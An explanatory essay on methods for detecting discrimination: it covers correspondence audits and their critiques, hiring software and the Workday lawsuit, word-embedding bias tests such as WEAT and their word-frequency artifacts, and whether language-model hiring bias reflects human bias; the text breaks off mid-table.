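Unlike real applicants, invented ones also don't choose where they apply. Heckman objected that a study of randomly chosen firms provides little evidence about the firms where Black workers actually end up, since people can avoid employers with a bad reputation. This is a fair point about wages and employment in the market as a whole, but it doesn't excuse an employer who discriminated, and having to avoid certain employers is itself a burden.

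Auditors can make their applicants more realistic by copying the mix of qualifications among real applicants. According to Neumark and Rich, this would also remove the bias from unequal variance, because the resumes would no longer all have the same artificial level of qualifications. But researchers seldom know who else applied. Employers do, so an audit run with an employer's cooperation could match the real mix more closely than one run from outside.

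### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

In a 2019 law review article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the question that audit studies are designed to answer. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, disguises himself as a white man and discovers that white people give each other things for free.

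Kohler-Hausmann holds that race is a social category, and that the meanings and disadvantages a society attaches to the category are part of what race is. She rejects the view that race is a trait a researcher can change while leaving the rest of the person the same. On her account, two applicants of different races with the same degree from the same school would differ in more than one trait, because the degree itself may have a different history and meaning for each. There is therefore no neutral list of things to hold constant. She concludes that calling a decision discriminatory requires a theory of what race is and of what people owe each other, which no experiment can supply.

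Nobody can assign a person a race, but one option is to study the employer's perception of race instead. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that an employer perceives an applicant's race at a particular moment, such as on reading a name. A researcher can randomise what the employer perceives at that moment, and everything that came earlier is already fixed. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) proposed treating race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and name, some of which an experiment can change. Dafoe and colleagues also hold that no experiment can manipulate race, but they think researchers can study beliefs about race, provided they decide which other beliefs to hold constant.

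Given these answers, the measurement is still valid, because replacing one name with another has some effect on callbacks, whatever race turns out to be. But Kohler-Hausmann has a point that they do not settle what to call the effect. If employers infer from the name Lakisha that an applicant is poor, a researcher has to decide whether that inference is part of how race works in America or a confounder to remove, and cannot determine this from the data. An auditor can report the effect of the names as a fact and then argue separately that it amounts to racial discrimination.

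### Deception and its costs

Researchers deceive employers and test them without their consent, because employers who know about a test will behave better. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, about 20,000 of the applications led an employer to contact somebody who did not exist. Recruiters lose time, and a real applicant may lose an interview to an invented one. Defenders reply that the burden on each employer is small, that the tests are meant to detect conduct the law already forbids, and that better evidence is hard to get. American courts have let organisations that run such tests sue over what they find.

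Sending several invented applications to the same vacancy can also distort the result. If a recruiter has three interview slots and receives eight invented applications, those applicants compete with each other, so a call to one makes a call to the next less likely. A recruiter who notices the pattern and rejects all eight treats both groups alike, which pulls the measured gap between them towards zero. Sending fewer applications to each vacancy reduces both risks, but researchers must then deceive more employers to get the same precision.

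### Generated photographs and text

AI image generators let researchers signal race without names. For *LinkedOut?*, Yulia Evsyukova, Felix Rusche and Wladislaw Mill (2025) created more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles and varied race only through AI-generated photographs. Users were 13% less likely to accept a connection request from a Black profile. The researchers then gave Black and white profiles the same networks, asked the new contacts for career advice, and found no direct discrimination at this stage. The harm came from the first step, because people with fewer contacts have fewer people to ask.

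Photographs of two real people differ in age, expression, attractiveness and much else. With an AI image generator, a researcher can keep the pose, clothes and background the same and change only the features that people associate with race. The two images then match more closely than any two human testers could. But the generator was trained on existing photographs, and if those showed Black and white people in different settings or moods, changing the race may also change the smile or the apparent age. The usual safeguard is a placebo test, in which human raters who know nothing about the study score every image for attractiveness, age and anything else that might sway an employer.

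Human raters also need to validate generated text. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 resumes and asked five language models to estimate salaries. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive phrases, which a language model had written to sound typically male or female. No human raters had validated the phrases. The models gave the male versions higher salaries in every comparison, by 1% to 2.8% on average.

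The team then took 300 of the resumes and varied the phrases and the names separately. The male phrases raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role tested, while the male name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. An auditor who had used such resumes on human employers, without the second experiment, would have blamed the applicant's sex for a difference that came largely from the phrases. A resume can also fail to signal the trait being tested. When the team asked four models to identify the applicants' race, they recognised the white versions as white only 8% of the time and mostly answered that they could not tell.

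### When software reads the application first

A callback used to mean that a person had read an application and liked it. Many employers now use software to score or sort applications before a recruiter looks at them. The callback rate is then the product of two shares:

callback rate = (share that the software passes) × (share of those that the recruiter calls)

An auditor sees only the product. In the invented example below, three quite different employers produce two results.

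| | Software passes (white / Black names) | Recruiter calls (white / Black names) | Callback rate (white / Black names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased recruiter** | 50% / 50% | 50% / 46% | 25% / 23% |
| **Biased software** | 50% / 46% | 50% / 50% | 25% / 23% |
| **Opposite biases** | 46% / 50% | 50% / 46% | 23% / 23% |

The third row is a realistic possibility. Gao and colleagues gave their hiring test to 14 language models, and only GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, favoured white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. These were general-purpose models that had to answer yes or no, and a commercial screening product may behave differently. Still, the gaps are about as large as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among big American employers. If a firm installed one of these models, its callback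 gap could disappear while its recruiters went on discriminating. Switching models could also change the gap even if the firm's staff stayed the same.

For some purposes, the combined figure for the software and the recruiters is enough, because a rejected applicant loses the same chance either way and the employer chose the software. According to Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026. But an auditor who wants to know whether recruiters are biased has to separate the two stages, either by checking the software's logs to see who got through or by running the same applications through the software.

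The lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells hiring software, involves the same difficulty. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023. He says that Workday's software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). More than 15,000 older applicants have joined the collective action, which the court has allowed only provisionally. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

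Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes a 10 November filing in which Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of people. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. It also says that the case concerns three different features, that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses which to turn on and how to configure them. If that is right, there may be no single screening practice to audit, and results could differ between employers that use the same vendor.

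In the other filing, Workday asks the judge to dissolve the age collective. Mills gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. Members must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. A rejected applicant would struggle to provide any, because a rejection looks the same whether it came from a recruiter or a program.

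## Do word embeddings reveal the biases of the people who wrote the text?

Researchers can't test a court for bias by sending it invented appeals, as they can test an employer with invented applicants. Some have instead tried to infer writers' attitudes from the large amounts of text that courts, police departments and newspapers produce, using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Scores based on embeddings have matched psychological tests, employment statistics and judges' rulings, but they have also shown gender bias in text whose words a computer had put in random order.

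### How a program learns an embedding

Word2vec, the program that social scientists use most, learns from pairs of neighbouring words. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (Matsui and Ferrara, 2022) gives the example "keep the bad away. The rope used to bring the good". If neighbours are the three words on each side, those of "rope" are "bad", "away", "the", "used", "to" and "bring".

The program starts by giving every word a list of random numbers. It then takes real pairs from the text, such as "rope" and "bring", mixes them with false pairs whose second word comes from a random draw, and estimates the chance that each pair is real:

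chance that the pair is real = σ(v · c)

Here v is the list for the word and c is the list for its neighbour. The dot product v · c multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. After each guess, the program adjusts both lists slightly to improve its next guess. Matsui and Ferrara call this a "fake" problem because researchers ignore the predictions and keep the lists.

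GloVe, another common program, first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in the text. It then sets each word's list of numbers so that the dot product of any two words' lists is close to the logarithm of that pair's count.

With either program, words that have similar neighbours get similar lists, even if they never occur together. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) explains that "doctor" and "lawyer" end up close to each other if both occur near "work" and "job". Differences between lists also carry meaning. If you take the list for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is typically "queen". Researchers can therefore treat the difference between "man" and "woman" as a gender direction and check where other words fall along it.

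A list of two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a list of 300 numbers, a common length, is an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

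### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, compares four sets of words. X and Y are the groups of interest, such as flowers and insects. A and B are the qualities, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each word w in X or Y gets an association score:

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size is then

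d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s across X and Y together)

Here is an invented example with two flowers, two insects, one pleasant word and one unpleasant word:

| | Cosine with "love" | Cosine with "filth" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rose** | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **daisy** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **moth** | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| **wasp** | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

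The flowers average 0.30 and the insects −0.10, a difference of 0.40. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.22, so d is about 1.8 (the maximum is 2).

To get a p-value, the researcher reassigns the words to X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Four words can go into two labelled pairs in six ways, and only the real split produces a difference of 0.40, so p is 1/6. That is the smallest p-value four words can give, so a test with so few words can never be significant. With 25 flowers and 25 insects there are about 126 trillion splits, so researchers check a random sample.

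Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, d measures how cleanly the two groups of words separate, not how strongly the text favours one. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, d would be the same. The p-value concerns a sample of words, and does not measure how many people wrote the text or whether they agreed with each other.

### The case for embeddings

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled the WEAT on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People are quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of how closely people associate the ideas.

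The team took its words from published IAT studies and a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. Their 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, which carries Caliskan's earlier surname, Caliskan-Islam, reports these effect sizes:

| Association | People (IAT) | Web text (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant** | 1.35 | 1.50 |
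| **Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant** | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| **White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant** | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| **Men with careers, women with family** | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| **Men with mathematics, women with arts** | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| **Men with science, women with arts** | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The effects in the two columns have the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable, because one is based on variation among people and the other on variation among words. The team reported finding every such bias they looked for, and got similar results with word2vec and a different body of text, Google News.

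They also tested the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's resume experiment. White names were closer to pleasant words than Black names were, with an effect size of 1.50. The draft treats this closeness as the counterpart of an invitation to interview, but that is an assumption, because the calculation doesn't include any employer's decisions.

The team measured how much closer the names of 50 occupations lay to female words than to male ones. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation, taken from American labour statistics for 2015.

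In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) trained embeddings on text from different periods and compared them with US Census data. The associations of occupations and ethnic groups shifted along with who did the jobs and who lived in the country. According to Stanford News (2018), the changes also matched the women's movement of the 1960s and the growth of Asian immigration. Researchers can't give the Implicit Association Test to people who have died, so there are few alternatives to embeddings for this kind of historical study.

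Kozlowski and colleagues draw the boldest conclusion, that embeddings contain bias "only because they accurately reflect cultural systems that are themselves rife with bias." Computer scientists had been working on ways to remove this bias, but for someone studying a culture, removing it would make the embeddings less accurate. Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items by gender, race and class, such as how masculine a steak is, and report that the embeddings closely matched the ratings.

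Purely random scores would not agree with reaction times, employment figures and survey answers, which come from different people by different methods. But the agreement with employment figures is also a reason to doubt that the scores show prejudice. If most nurses are women, accurate reporters will often write "she" near "nurse", whatever they think about women's careers. The list of unpleasant words has the same weakness, since it includes "jail" and "poverty". In a country that imprisons Black people at a higher rate, truthful reporting could move Black names closer to those words.

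Auditors also don't know who wrote the text collected from the web. As Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge, such collections do not represent any one population. To audit an institution, auditors need text written by the people whose conduct is in question.

### From a culture to a court

*Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, 2024) studied judges on the US circuit courts, the federal appeal courts just below the Supreme Court. No IAT scores existed for these judges, and the average judge had cast only 27 votes in gender-related cases that researchers had coded, too few to measure an attitude. But the judges had written 380,000 published opinions between 1890 and 2013.

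The team trained a separate GloVe embedding on each judge's majority opinions and calculated a score they call gender slant:

slant = cos(male − female, career − family)

The "male" average is the average of the vectors for ten words such as "he" and "man", and the female, career and family averages also use ten words each. The slant is near 1 if the step from female to male points the same way as the step from family to career, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Almost every judge had a positive slant, but the size varied.

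Training an embedding on one person's writing is difficult because small bodies of text give unstable results. The team drew 25 random samples from each judge's sentences, trained an embedding on each sample and took the median slant. They then checked whether the gender direction separated common male first names from female ones. It often didn't for judges who had written little, so the team kept only the 139 judges with at least 1.5 million words, out of about 1,000 who had served.

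The slant agreed with other evidence about the judges. It was lower for women, younger judges and judges with daughters, and judges with a lower slant more often wrote "he or she". A law student compared pairs of opinions, all in favour of women's rights, and less often chose the higher-slant judge's opinion as the more empathetic towards women.

The team then looked at how slant related to decisions. The courts assign cases to judges more or less at random within each circuit and year, so high-slant and low-slant judges heard comparable cases. A judge whose slant was one standard deviation higher was 4.1 percentage points more likely to vote against expanding women's rights.

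The team also tested whether the gap between appeal judges' reversal rates for female and male district judges, whose courts are one level down, grew with the appeal judge's slant. Women's decisions might differ from men's in a way that justifies a different reversal rate, but any such difference should affect all appeal judges alike. The gap grew by 1 percentage point for each standard deviation of slant, about 5% of the average reversal rate. Senior judges with a higher slant were also 1.7 percentage points less likely to let a woman write the court's opinion. They cited women's opinions less as well, though that result is weaker.

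Random assignment makes the cases comparable, but the judges still differ from one another. A conservative judge might write about women in a traditional way and also vote against expanding their rights, without the first causing the second. Ash and colleagues controlled for the judges' sex, politics and other characteristics. They also found that slant had little or no effect on how judges treated colleagues who belonged to a minority, came from another age group or were appointed by a Democratic president. Slant did predict conservative votes in other divisive cases, but less strongly than in cases about gender.

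This study gives more direct evidence of an institution's conduct than any of the work on web text, because the same people wrote the text and made the decisions. But its results are averages across many judges, so a 1-point difference in reversals is no basis for accusing any one of them.

### Rare names look unpleasant

The most damaging evidence against the WEAT comes from a study that at first seemed to confirm it, *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then continued its training on 500,000 tweets from each area to produce an embedding for each. They ran the WEAT on each embedding with the standard lists of white and Black names and pleasant and unpleasant words,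 and repeated the procedure five times to average out random variation.

They compared the results with five measures of racial animus. Implicit bias is the area's average IAT score, and explicit bias is how much more warmly people say they feel towards white Americans. Two others come from surveys about racial resentment and affirmative action, and the last is residential segregation. The figures below show how many standard deviations each measure changes when the WEAT score rises by one, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

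| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| **Standard controls** | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| **Black share of population** | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| **Black share of names** | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

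All five correlations are significant with or without the usual adjustments for poverty, education, population and region. Three have the wrong sign. Areas with more anti-Black language, according to the WEAT, had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation.

Van Loon and colleagues then controlled for the share of names in each area's tweets that were distinctively Black, and none of the five correlations remained significant.

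People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency. A rare name therefore ends up closer to unpleasant words, even if nobody has written anything unpleasant about the people who have it.

A simplified model shows how this gets into the score. Suppose that the cosine of a name and another word is the sum of a part that reflects meaning and a part f(name) × f(word), where f is higher for more common words. Averaging over the lists gives

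difference between white and Black names = difference in meaning + (F_white − F_Black) × (F_pleasant − F_unpleasant)

where each F is the average f of a list. If F is 0.3 for white names, −0.1 for Black names, 0.2 for pleasant words and 0.1 for unpleasant ones, the last term is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The test would report anti-Black bias even if the text described both groups identically. In an area where people mention Black names as often as white ones, the false bias would be zero.

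Black names are rarer in tweets from places where fewer Black people live, so the WEAT indirectly measured how few Black residents an area had. This would also explain the wrong signs if segregation and racial resentment tend to be lower in those places.

Van Loon and colleagues call the linguistic bias they had detected a complete artifact, which is a slightly stronger claim than their regression supports. A correlation can lose significance without disappearing, and the one for segregation is −0.12 both with the standard controls and with the control for names. The WEAT score and the name count also overlap heavily, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of either. Still, the data don't support reading the scores as racial animus, and a researcher who had used only the standard controls would have published five significant findings.

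### Gender bias in shuffled text

An experiment can isolate the effect of frequency more cleanly than a regression can. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so if a word was still closer to "she" than to "he", the way people had used it in their writing could not be the reason.

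The embeddings still showed gender bias. Common words scored as male with both word2vec and GloVe, and rare words scored as female with GloVe. This is probably because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million times, so common words are closer to "he" in frequency.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, show how much word frequency can distort measures of gender stereotypes in ordinary text. They randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until the word was much rarer. The remaining contexts of "he" were still typical of the originals, so a good measure of stereotypes should have hardly changed. With GloVe, however, "war" and "battle" could come out as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could come out as male. They also trained embeddings on shuffled text using 78 combinations of program and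 settings, and in all of them the similarity of two words depended on their frequencies.

The alternative proposed in the 2023 paper does without embeddings. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For the bias of a word x between female words A and male words B, the formula reduces to

bias = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

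where P(x | A) is the chance of finding x near a female word. Suppose "nurse" makes up 6 in every 10,000 words near female words and 2 in every 10,000 near male ones. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is 1.1. It doesn't matter that the text contains far more male words, because each chance is a share of the words near its own group. In the shuffled Wikipedia, this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly towards male bias throughout.

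Counting has its own drawbacks, because it is noisy for rare words and only registers words that occur near each other, whereas an embedding can link two words through shared neighbours. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, counts sentences that contain both a job and a gendered word. It notes that this can produce errors, such as counting "he went to the doctor" as a reference to a male doctor.

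Ash and colleagues considered using a count for their judges but decided against it because the median judge had written only 38 sentences containing both a female word and a family word. Someone auditing a single official may therefore have to choose between a count with too little data and an embedding that word frequency can distort.

The judges' slant could have this fault too. If a judge seldom mentions women, and if career words are more common in legal writing than family words, the two directions in the formula would partly align because both run from rare words to common ones. The judge would then get a higher slant without having used any stereotypes. The slant would still predict rulings, but the actual predictor might be how little a judge writes about women. Adding the frequencies of the male and female words to the regression would test this directly.

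Word frequency is a less likely explanation for the correlation with occupations than for the racial results. Frequency might push a common job title towards "he", but "nurse" and "teacher" are common words that lean female, while "plumber" and "machinist" are rarer and lean male. In the racial test, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some Black names because they were too rare in 840 billion words of text, and they dropped as many white names at random to keep the sets the same size. The Black names that remained may well have been rarer than the white ones. Van Loon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan in which the measured bias against minority names was highly correlated with how often the names appeared.

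Changes in word frequency can distort historical comparisons. If writers mention women more often in one decade than in the one before, an embedding score could change even if the descriptions of women stayed the same.

### The choice of words

All of these measures depend on someone's choice of words to represent a group or a quality. In *Bad Seeds* (2021), Maria Antoniak and David Mimno collected word lists from earlier studies and showed that features of the lists can alter the measured bias. Researchers often reuse a list made for one purpose on a quite different kind of text.

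Poorly chosen word lists can mislead an auditor, as legal writing shows. The usual lists for gender contain first names, which are rare in judicial opinions, so Ash and colleagues built new ones from the most frequent suitable words in the opinions. The choice of which quality to test for an association with gender mattered even more. The researchers found little evidence that the opinions as a whole associated men with positive words and women with negative ones, and an auditor who had run only that test might have cleared the courts. But the lists for career and family revealed a stereotype in nearly every judge.

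Even careful word lists can be unbalanced. The family words in the judges study include "husband", "father", "son", "brother" and "brothers", but only two female words, "wife" and "mother". If this imbalance has any effect, it probably makes the measured slant too low, because it pulls the family end of the scale towards men. Ash and colleagues guarded against such problems by leaving out one career or family word at a time and by varying the length of the lists from 5 to 15 words.

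An auditor should test several word lists and report all the results. If only one list produces a finding, the finding may reflect the choice of words in that list rather than a bias in the text.

### Repairs and replacements

Recent work has tried to fix the geometry of embeddings. In some of them, nearly all the arrows point in roughly the same direction. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, report that two random arrows from the language model GPT-2 have an average cosine similarity of 0.997, which leaves almost no room for differences in meaning. Their remedy, called whitening, subtracts the average arrow and then rescales the space so that the arrows vary equally in every direction:

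z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is a word's original arrow, μ is the average arrow, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers in the arrows vary together.

The team ran ten standard WEATs on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Before whitening, GPT-2's embeddings associated pleasantness more with weapons than with musical instruments, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, the effect size was 1.05, in the expected direction. Whitening also brought GPT-2's similarities much closer to people's judgements of which words are alike. It had little benefit for word2vec, whose vectors were already well spread out.

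Eight of the 12 results that disappeared came from tests for racial bias. In a GloVe embedding, the effect size for the longer of two lists of names fell from 0.95 to 0.24 and was no longer significant, but both tests that used the shorter list still gave significant results. Ono and colleagues don't know why the effects shrank most in the race tests. Word frequency is a plausible reason, because Valentini and colleagues found that the directions in which word2vec's vectors vary most are closely related to frequency, and whitening reduces the variation along those directions. The 2026 study didn't test this explanation, so an auditor who whitens an embedding should still control for frequency.

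In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) focus more on how researchers justify such scores than on the geometry. They object to the habit of calculating a distance between arrows and simply calling it "bias" or "creativity". They reviewed 17 influential papers that propose measures of social concepts. Eleven properly reported whether the measure was stable, but none fully showed that it was distinct from things like topic and style. The sample is small and no second rater checked the coding, so the difference between those two results matters more than the exact counts.

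They recommend first testing how well nuisance variables, such as topic and length, predict the score, and then testing whether the score helps to predict a trusted human label once those variables are in the model. In their example, the score estimates whether an online comment expresses gratitude. Topic alone explained 78% of the variation in the score, which is a warning sign, but the score still improved the prediction of the human labels. Van Loon and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they controlled for name frequency, and the WEAT failed it.

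Li and colleagues also suggest having a language model rewrite each text to remove the quality of interest while keeping the topic, then subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's. This could remove the influence of topic, but any bias in the model's rewriting would affect the measurement.

Researchers can also test individual writers rather than whole collections of text. *POLAR* (2026) calculates an effect size and a p-value for each user of a social network. This would be useful to an institution's auditor, who cannot tell from a police department's single score whether a few officers are hostile or everyone is mildly biased. However, Ash and colleagues needed 1.5 million words per judge, and few officers write that much.

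### Which uses survive

Embeddings are still useful for describing a body of text, such as which jobs a country's schoolbooks associate with women. Where there is enough text, pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the better first choice, because anyone can look up the sentences it was calculated from. Historical comparisons using embeddings can also be valid if researchers show that changes in word frequency don't explain the differences.

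Comparing officials within one institution is harder but still possible. Another audit would need the same advantages as the judges study. The judges all wrote in the same genre and had written a great deal, and their cases were randomly assigned, so the researchers could fairly check the scores against decisions.

A comparison of two police departments by the names in their reports would lack most of these advantages. If officers in both cities write about Black and white residents in exactly the same way, but one city has far fewer Black residents, Black names will be rarer in its reports, and its officers will probably get a higher bias score on the WEAT. An auditor could delete sentences at random until the two groups of names are equally common in each city, then rerun the test. Any remaining difference could still come from the kinds of incidents the officers had to describe. To learn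 whether the officers treat people differently, the auditor would have to compare the scores with records of what they did, such as whom they searched.

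## When a language model discriminates, does that show that people do?

A researcher can also ask a language model to make a decision, such as which of two applicants to interview, instead of measuring distances between words. Hiring tests and simulated opinion polls give little support for treating a model's repeated choice of white applicants as a finding about people, even though people wrote the text the model learned from.

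### The mirror argument

If the people who wrote a model's pre-training text judge Black and white people differently, a model predicts their words better by copying the difference, so training pushes it to do so. The model's choices between imaginary applicants should then reflect the writers' attitudes. Those choices might also reveal attitudes that people hide from interviewers, because the writers didn't know that anyone would use their text this way.

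Survey researchers have taken this idea furthest. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Lisa Argyle and colleagues proposed that a language model contains the answer patterns of many kinds of people, and that describing a person in the prompt can produce the matching pattern. They named this property algorithmic fidelity. They gave GPT-3 short life histories based on real participants in an American election survey and had it answer as those people. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) reports that the correlations among the simulated answers to a set of political questions resembled those among the real answers. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments.

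Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) apply similar reasoning to discrimination in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*. They argue that language models have acquired human biases about race, age, disability, religion and every other important social category that researchers have tested. But they also argue that models do more than reproduce human biases, because the biases are typically stronger in models than in people and some have no obvious human source. In one experiment, models developed preferences among invented social groups whose members were equally able.

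Even someone who is sure that human bias gets into models therefore can't reason backwards from a particular bias in a model to the people behind it. A rough breakdown is

bias in a model's answers = what it learned from people's writing + what post-training added + what the test added

Only the first term is about writers in general. Post-training material also comes partly from people, but the developer selects it, and other models may have written some of it.

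### One match in fourteen

The hiring test by Gao and colleagues does not consistently support the idea that models mirror human discrimination. The 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by about two percentage points, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues measured among large American employers. But none of the 13 newer models shared this preference, and nine favoured Black names. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, likewise found that models rating applicants for teaching jobs slightly favoured women and non-white candidates.

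Language models' preference for white applicants disappeared between 2023 and 2024, and many models showed the opposite preference. American employers probably didn't change in the same way, since field experiments had found no decline in their preference for white applicants over the previous quarter of a century. Gao and colleagues more plausibly suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced pro-white patterns in its pre-training text and that developers' later post-training reversed them. However, they tested no models that had only been pre-trained. OpenAI had post-trained GPT-3.5-turbo as well, so its preference for white names could have come from either stage.

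The match with human employers is also limited, because it holds in percentage points but not on two other scales. The gap between White and Black names was about two points in both cases, but GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes to 91% of applications, while the employers contacted about a quarter. In relative terms, White names got about 2% more callbacks than Black names from the model and 9% more from the employers. If applicants get a callback when their quality passes a threshold, and quality follows a bell curve, the penalty for a Black name was about 0.13 standard deviations with the model and 0.07 with the employers.

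The results for sex also differ. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas the employer study found almost no average difference between men and women. If the model reproduced employers' biases, it should have matched both of the study's results.

With 14 models, one of them could easily match by luck. Suppose a model's gap has nothing to do with employers and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 points in favour of white names and 3 points in favour of Black names. It will then land within half a point of the human figure one time in six. The chance that at least one of 14 such models does so is

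1 − (5/6)¹⁴ = 92%

Real models resemble each other more than this calculation assumes, so 92% is only a rough estimate. But a researcher who had tested only GPT-3.5-turbo could not have told whether its result reflected human bias or matched it by coincidence.

### Models before and after post-training

Testing the same model before and after post-training shows directly what post-training adds. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, did this as part of a study of 29 models, 20 post-trained and nine only pre-trained. They generated candidates for 177 occupations, each with a known amount of education, experience and skill. A short block on each resume stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times.

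Because the team had every qualification as a number, they could estimate how much weight each model put on it, using

log (chance of choosing candidate i / chance of choosing candidate j) = β × (difference in race) + δ × (difference in qualifications)

with similar terms for sex and disability. If β is zero, race makes no difference between equally qualified candidates. For the post-trained models, β was 0.079 in favour of Black candidates, which raises their odds by 8%. In a choice between two otherwise identical candidates, the Black candidate would win about 52% of the time. Being a woman raised the odds by 13%, and having a disability lowered them by 6%.

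The team compared its results with a meta-analysis of correspondence studies, in which employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses. The post-trained models instead favored Black applicants, by an average of 9%. The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because an employer can call both applicants or neither, while the model had to pick one. The difference in direction is more informative. Both employers and the models disadvantaged disabled applicants, but the employers' penalty was much larger, at 41% fewer positive responses.

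Ten of the comparisons matched a post-trained model with its pre-trained version. The weight on being Black was 0.019 before post-training and 0.096 after, so about 80% of the final advantage appeared during post-training. The same was true for women. For disability, about 60% of the final penalty appeared during post-training.

These results conflict with Gao and colleagues' explanation. If GPT-3.5-turbo got its preference for white names from pre-training text, other pre-trained models should show it too. But the models Wang and colleagues tested leaned slightly the other way.

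### Were the pre-trained models doing the task?

The pre-trained models may not really have been choosing employees. An extra year of work experience raised a candidate's odds of being chosen by 10% with the pre-trained models and by 69% with the post-trained ones. Qualifications and demographics together explained almost none of the pre-trained models' choices. These models haven't been trained to follow long instructions and answer "1" or "2". A model that answers nearly at random will treat every group almost equally, whatever prejudices its training text contains.

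Random answers shrink every weight. Let b be a model's underlying preference by race, w the value it puts on a qualification, and s the amount of randomness in its choices. The weights in the formula above are then

β = b / s and δ = w / s

Less randomness makes both weights larger, but their ratio stays the same. To find out whether post-training changed the role of race, an auditor should therefore check whether the weight on race grew faster than the weights on qualifications. This table does so for the ten matched pairs:

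| | Weight before post-training | Weight after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 times |
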